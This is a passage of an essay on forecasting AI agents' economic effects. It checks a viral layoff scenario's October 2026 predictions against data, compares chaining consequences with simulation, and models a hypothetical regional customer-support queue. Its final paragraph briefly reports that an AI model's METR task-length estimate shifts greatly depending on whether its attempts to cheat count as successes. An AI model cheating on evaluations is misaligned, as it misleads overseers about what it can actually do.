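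Flight ends with five conditions for a lasting collapse in demand: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, hardly any new investment to absorb the profits, and no limits on computing power. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance, all five would hold only 3% of the time. But several are stricter than the scenario requires. The scenario's 10.2% unemployment is a severe recession but far short of total replacement, and a government response that arrives two years late could do much the same damage as none. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of conditions stricter than the forecast needs makes it look less likely than it is.

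Flight cited data from early 2026 showing that advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier and that the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. These figures were evidence against a crisis already under way, but they were little help in predicting 2027, particularly because agents spread much faster later in 2026.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong largely sided with the critics but thought a milder version of the essay's scenario was possible. This version resembles the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Wages could stagnate this way without any spiral, as long as most of the gains went to owners.

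Both firms have money at stake. Lichtenberg describes CitriniResearch as the top finance publication on Substack, a newsletter platform, with a reputation built on spotting investments early. A dramatic memo attracts readers, and its writers are also investors who refer to "our portfolios". Citadel Securities is a market maker, which earns money by standing ready to buy and sell securities. Its rebuttal went to institutional clients, with a notice that it wasn't investment research. This doesn't show that either argument is wrong, but it is a good reason to check the claims against outside data.

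### The claims for October 2026

The scenario contains several claims about October 2026, the month in which it has share prices peak.

| Claim in the scenario | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 | Record close of 7,819 on October 6 | Close |
| The Nasdaq passes 30,000 | Nasdaq Composite at 27,600; narrower Nasdaq 100 at about 31,280 | Miss, unless it meant the Nasdaq 100 |
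| Job openings are below 5.5 million | 7.7 million | Clear miss |
| Openings are down 15% in a year | About the same as a year earlier | Clear miss |
| White-collar openings are collapsing | Up in finance and in professional services that month | Miss |
| The ten-year Treasury yield starts to fall from 4.3% | Between 5.2% and 5.4% in early October | Miss |

The closing levels come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), and the Nasdaq 100 figure from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026). Investors usually mean the Composite when they say "the Nasdaq", and it was 8% short.

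Job openings are the most important test because they concern the first stage of the chain. The October total of 7.7 million was the highest since May 2024, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), and 40% above the scenario's 5.5 million. The scenario's 15% decline also implies a starting point of about 6.5 million openings in October 2025, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) first put that month at 7.7 million. A 15% fall from 7.7 million would have left 6.5 million openings, not 5.5 million.

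Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services between September and October. Openings across the whole economy rose by only 214,000, so they fell slightly outside these two sectors. Layoffs stayed near historic lows, at 1% of jobs a month. These figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse in office work, although a single month's data are noisy and totals for all ages can hide the weak hiring of young people that payroll records show.

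Investors in government bonds weren't preparing for a slump in spending either. In the scenario, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds starts to fall because investors expect consumers to spend less. The actual yield climbed as high as 5.36% on October 7, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Wall Street retreats from its record as stocks fall worldwide* (2026).

The most striking match is the date of the peak. The S&P 500 did reach a high in October, and by November 20 it had fallen about 10% from that high (Associated Press, *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops*, 2026). The index closed down 3.7% that day, and the Nasdaq Composite was by then down for the year (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*).

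But the causes were almost the reverse of those in the scenario. In the scenario, shares stay roughly flat after October while AI suppliers continue to prosper, and the large falls come in 2027, after consumers have stopped spending. In reality, AI and chip companies led the fall. Investors doubted that the industry's valuations and spending were justified, and candidates who wanted to slow the building of data centres had just won elections. A reader who checked only the date would wrongly conclude that the scenario had predicted this fall.

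The correct forecasts are therefore weak evidence for the loop. Economic growth was also strong, at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, roughly in line with the scenario. But anyone optimistic about AI could have forecast record share prices and strong growth without believing that layoffs would follow. The scenario differed from ordinary optimism in its forecasts about jobs and bond yields, which were wrong.

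The later links remain untested. No mass layoffs have led consumers to cut back, so nobody has been able to observe whether firms would respond by automating more, or whether well-paid borrowers would default. The missed predictions make the whole chain less likely on its published timetable, since the later stages depend on job losses that should have been visible by now. A slower version could still begin in 2027 or later. To keep it testable, its supporters would have to set new dates before seeing the data. They would also have to say what would count as a failure, since the authors offered a scenario and wrote that they were certain that parts of it wouldn't happen.

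A crisis could also have a different cause. AI investment supported much of the year's growth, so if the November fall in share prices leads companies to cancel data centres, unemployment could rise because firms are spending too little on AI. Someone who looked only at the unemployment rate might conclude that the scenario had been right after all.

### A forecast that moved the market

The scenario affected the economy it described. Lichtenberg reports that it "spooked markets" in the week after it appeared. It wasn't the only cause of the fall in markets, because investors were already nervous. On February 17, five days before the date on the memo, *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (Flight, 2026) described markets as dominated by fears of AI replacing workers and businesses. Researchers could estimate the memo's own effect by comparing share price changes in the first hours of trading between the companies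 it names as victims, such as DoorDash, American Express and Mastercard, and similar companies it leaves out.

A lower share price can change what a company does. In the scenario, firms whose shares have fallen by 40% to 60% cut staff to pay for AI because their boards demand answers. A frightening enough forecast could start that process by itself:

forecast of layoffs → (−) share prices → (−) pressure to cut costs → (+) layoffs

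The forecast could also prevent layoffs by prompting governments to act. So far neither effect seems to have lasted. The S&P 500 set new records in August and October, and layoffs stayed low. Nobody has shown that companies or governments changed course because of the memo, so there is little reason to think its warning prevented the job losses it predicted.

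## Choosing a method for a given question

Consequence chaining takes little enough work to use on almost any question about AI agents, while a simulation is worth the effort for only a few. The two methods are also prone to different errors, so the choice depends on which errors would matter most.

| | Consequence chaining | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Dozens of effects, from office rents to court cases | A few loops, because every link needs an equation and numbers |
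| Cost | An afternoon for a small group | Often months |
| Finding loops | Good, if the group checks which arrows lead back to an earlier cause | Limited to the loops its author included |
| Pattern over time | Poor, because opposing chains look equally strong | Good, if the main loops are there |
| Timing | A separate guess for each link | Calculated, but no better than the estimates of the delays |
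| Ease of checking | Easy if each link has a date | Harder, because different models can fit the same data |

Two examples support the last row, even though a simulation consists of exact equations. Readers could check the CitriniResearch scenario's dated claims within eight months, whereas World3's four scenarios all stayed close to the data for decades.

### Why people need help with stocks and flows

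The first reason to use simulation is that people do the same job badly in their heads, as Booth Sweeney and Sterman's bathtub task showed. *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) investigated why. Of 173 graduate students who did the department store task, 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and only 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake, which 29% made on the first question, was to choose the minute when the number of people inside was rising fastest. The researchers call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows.

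They then tested possible explanations for the low scores one at a time. Cutting the data from 30 minutes to 12 gave scores of 52% and 41%, which was not a significant improvement. A table or a written list worked no better than a graph. Undergraduates who got a version about a bathtub or two cars did no better than those who got the store version. Overall, only 28% and 26% of the undergraduates answered the two questions correctly.

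In another experiment, students could leave an hour-long session early if they got everything right. On the first attempt, 16% and 13% answered the two questions correctly. Of those who learned that an answer was wrong, only about 15% corrected it on the next attempt. More than 80% had succeeded by the sixth attempt, but the rest never did.

This error probably carries over to the effects of AI agents, because unemployed workers, undiscovered faults and unread claims are all stocks. But the tasks contained no feedback, and anyone could solve them in a spreadsheet by adding arrivals and subtracting departures. The experiments are therefore a much better reason to do this arithmetic than to build a model with dozens of feedback loops. The students also had exact figures for both flows, which forecasters of AI's effects rarely have.

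### Simple and complex forecasts

In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) argue the opposite. They found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. In 84% of the comparisons, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that reported the size of the errors, complex methods had errors that were 27% larger on average. They call their estimate crude because the studies defined simplicity differently, but they spent more than two years asking for contrary evidence and received little.

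They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand and explain how it works, however many variables it has. A small simulation can meet this definition, but a long chain of consequences does not if nobody can explain how its author arrived at the final probability.

The evidence closest to system dynamics concerns economic models whose equations affect one another. Green and Armstrong cite five studies of these models, and the interacting equations did not improve accuracy in any of them. But 62 of the 97 comparisons are about extrapolation, which continues a pattern in past data, often only a few months ahead.

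Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, criticise a companion paper that advised forecasters always to be conservative. They accept this advice for the average case, but show that it can make forecasts worse in particular cases. They reanalysed 998 monthly data series. On those where the ranking of methods stayed stable, ARIMA, a fairly complex statistical method, did about 35% better than some simpler ones. They recommend choosing a method by studying the data in question. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners*, report that complex machine learning also won the M5 competition to forecast Walmart's sales, although they doubt that this will happen again.

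Walmart's data contained tens of thousands of similar series. A society adopts AI agents only once, and the data cover only a few years, so a complex model is unlikely to learn its parameters in the same way, which favours simple methods. But extrapolation works best when the future resembles the past, and many second-order effects matter because they would break a trend. A forecast of no change is a good benchmark for next year's employment, but it can't predict a shortage of experts that begins eight years after firms stop training them.

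Green and Armstrong also describe simulated interaction, a simple method for links that depend on how opponents react to each other. People play the parties to a conflict, and the decision they reach becomes the forecast. Across eight conflicts, these forecasts had 47% less error than those of game theory experts. People who only thought hard about the roles did little better than guessing. A group that wants to know how a union, a regulator and an employer would respond to automation could try this method before writing an equation for their responses.

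### What forecaster panels contribute

Many models of AI's effects depend on how fast AI improves, which the models can't predict. A panel of forecasters can supply a range of estimates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Respondents said what they expected overall, and then what they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all customer service work.

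About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. The median economist expects 58.3% in 2050, or 55% if AI progress is rapid. A modeller can compare a simulation with these conditional forecasts, or use the scenarios as inputs.

There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. If progress is rapid, the economists' combined forecasts for 2050 run from about 45% to 65%, even after excluding the highest and lowest tenths. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagree about long-run effects mainly because they have different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how soon it will arrive. The feedback loops are a large part of what the experts disagree about, so a panel can't replace an analysis of those loops.

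Panels have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its questions were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially.

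A newer panel's forecasts also lagged behind AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the length of software task, measured in human expert time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. A model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. Anyone who uses a panel's median for AI progress should therefore also run the simulation with faster progress.

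AI models may soon make such forecasts very cheap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters on a continuing test of forecasting. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair. The test also began only in 2024, so its results can't yet show whether models or superforecasters are better at forecasting social changes that take ten years.

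### How much error a decision can tolerate

A model can help someone choose a policy even if it forecasts poorly. In *A Technique for Estimating the Progress of System Dynamics*, Peterson and Müller (2026) built a test bed to measure how poor the forecasts can be. It contains two copies of Forrester's 1968 model of a growing company, one representing the real company and the other representing the managers' model of it.

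The company decides each month how much production capacity to order. In month 25 its sales staff suddenly become more or less effective, and in month 75 they return to normal. Peterson and Müller compared two ways of deciding. The first is a fixed rule based on how long customers wait for delivery, with settings that give the best average profit across five such disturbances. The second is to re-plan every month. The managers' model takes the company's current stocks, such as its backlog and capacity, and finds the series of orders that should earn the most over the next several years. The company carries out only the first month of that plan, then makes a new plan the next month.

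| Change in sales effectiveness | Profit with the fixed rule | Profit with monthly re-planning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50% | 9.93 | 27.2 | 174% |
| −25% | 62.6 | 77.4 | 24% |
| None | 180 | 196 | 9% |
| +25% | 378 | 442 | 17% |
| +50% | 709 | 937 | 32% |

(The gains in the table follow from the profits. The draft paper's own percentages differ slightly, and it gives 12% for the fourth row.)

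In these runs the managers' model was a perfect copy of the company, so Peterson and Müller next gave it a wrong forecast. Sales effectiveness fell by 50%, but the model expected a fall of only 25%. Re-planning still earned more than twice as much as the fixed rule. The advantage shrank when the error was much larger and disappeared when it was extreme.

Monthly correction explains the result. When sales drop, the company at first orders too much capacity because its model is too optimistic. The model is never adjusted for its forecast errors, but each month it is updated with the true amount of unused capacity. As unused capacity grows, the most profitable plan is to order less.

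This evidence is encouraging but limited. The managers' model had the right structure and only one wrong number, and it received exact figures for every stock. Someone modelling the real effects of AI agents would have neither advantage. Peterson and Müller, who work for a company that makes simulation software, call the results preliminary. They also concede that re-planning has more freedom than a fixed rule, and that few organisations use their models this way.

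A poor forecast can also be good enough when a decision only requires comparing policies. A model that overestimates layoffs by 40% under every policy still ranks the policies correctly, but the ranking can change if the error is larger for one policy than for another. Monthly correction works only for problems that managers can measure and undo. They can spot unused capacity quickly, but they may not notice a loss of skill for years.

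### A region that hands customer support to agents

The two methods work best together. Suppose that in January 2027 most firms in a region switch to AI agents for first-line customer support, the first response to a call or message. About 1,000 human specialists still handle the cases the agents pass on. The regional government can pay to retrain former first-line staff as specialists, which takes six months. It has to decide how many to retrain and when to start.

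A group begins by listing consequences. It then marks the chains that return to an earlier cause and gives each link an indicator and a date.

| Chain of consequences | Loop? | Indicators and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Former support staff spend less → local firms sell less → they automate more | Reinforcing | Former staff's incomes (July 2027), local sales (December 2027), local firms' spending on agents (December 2028) |
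| Contacting a firm gets easier → customers do it more → agents pass on more cases | No | Contacts (February 2027), cases passed on (March 2027) |
| Cases wait → customers chase them → specialists have less time → more cases wait | Reinforcing | Share of waiting cases that customers chase (February 2027), specialists' time spent on chasers (March 2027), cases waiting (April 2027) |
| Cases wait → customers give up → fewer cases wait | Balancing | Share of waiting cases that customers drop (February 2027), cases waiting (April 2027) |
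| First-line jobs disappear → fewer people gain the experience to become specialists → firms let agents settle harder cases | Reinforcing | Applicants with first-line experience (December 2028), hard cases that agents settle (December 2029) |
| Customers complain → parliament requires firms to offer a human → firms rehire | Balancing | Complaints (June 2027), a new law (December 2028), support vacancies (December 2029) |
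| Call centres close → office rents fall | No | Empty offices (July 2027), rents (December 2027) |

The group should also write down what evidence would count against each link. For example, if contacts have not risen by at least 10% in February, the second chain is in doubt.

Most of these loops can't change the decision about retraining. If the loop through local spending has a gain of 0.2, it increases the lost wages by a quarter. That matters for the government's budget, but most of the firms' customers live elsewhere, so it hardly affects the number of support cases. The loops through experience and new laws will probably take two years or more to have an effect. Only the two loops through the queue are fast enough, so the group simulates those.

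Customers used to contact the firms a million times a month, and now do so 1.2 million times. The agents pass on 10% of these contacts, or 120,000 cases. Each specialist can handle 110 cases a month, which makes 110,000 in total. Then:

cases waiting next month = cases waiting × (1 + chasing − giving up) + new cases − cases specialists can handle

Here "chasing" is the extra work that waiting customers cause each month, as a share of the cases waiting, and "giving up" is the share of cases they drop. Suppose chasing is 10% and giving up is 30% when people chase their own cases. When AI agents do it for them, suppose the figures are 15% and 5%, because an agent doesn't get tired of waiting. The table shows how many cases are waiting after 18 months.

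| Retraining | People chase their own cases | Customers' agents chase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49,000 | 456,000 |
| 100 people, starting now | 0 | 221,000 |
| 200 people, starting now | 0 | 0 |
| 200 people, starting in six months | 0 | 286,000 |

If people follow up on their own cases, the queue levels off at about 50,000 even without retraining, but only because 15,000 customers a month give up. When agents follow up for them, 200 new specialists clear the queue if they start training now. If they start six months later, they never catch up, because by then the queue creates more work than they can handle.

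The share of customers who give up is a better early warning than the size of the queue. It differs from the start (30% when people do the chasing, 5% when agents do), and firms can find it in their records. Without retraining, the queue reaches 24,000 cases after three months with people and 33,000 with agents, a difference that a busy season could hide.

The government can therefore start 100 people in January, check that share in February, and start another 100 at the beginning of March if customers rarely give up. If customers' agents are chasing cases, the queue then peaks at about 91,000 cases and clears after 23 months, compared with 17 months if all 200 start in January. But the government avoids training 100 people it may not need.

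### Where the combined procedure can fail

The number of people to retrain is much less certain than the advice to start early. If the agents pass on 123,000 cases a month instead of 120,000, an error of 2.5%, 200 people starting now can't stop the queue from growing when customers' agents chase. The queue depends on the difference between two large flows, so a small error in either has a large effect. Even so, starting now leaves 122,000 cases in the queue after 18 months, compared with 423,000 if retraining starts later.

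Better AI could make the retraining pointless. If an upgrade lets the agents pass on 9% of contacts instead of 10%, specialists receive 108,000 cases a month and no queue forms. Since panels have tended to underestimate AI progress, the group should look for training that would also be useful in other jobs.

The list of consequences may also lack an important loop, and the simulation will then lack it too. Sterman's example is oil. Some economists' models include prices, which encourage exploration, but assume there is always more oil to find. Some geological models include the limit on supply but leave out the effect of prices on exploration and technology. Each group of experts omitted a loop that the other considered obvious. A list written only by support managers would probably have left out the customers' own agents.

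A group can also discard a loop too early. The shortage of people with first-line experience doesn't affect a decision about the next 18 months, but it could determine whether the region has enough specialists in 2032. The government would have to bring that loop back when it plans for the longer term.

Finally, an indicator can stop measuring what it used to. Managers who want a shorter queue might close a case whenever a customer takes a week to reply, and the records would then show more customers giving up. Measures of AI progress have a similar problem. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A forecast that agents would manage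 100-hour tasks by then would be wrong under the first rule and right under the second, so forecasters need to specify the scoring rule as well as the date.
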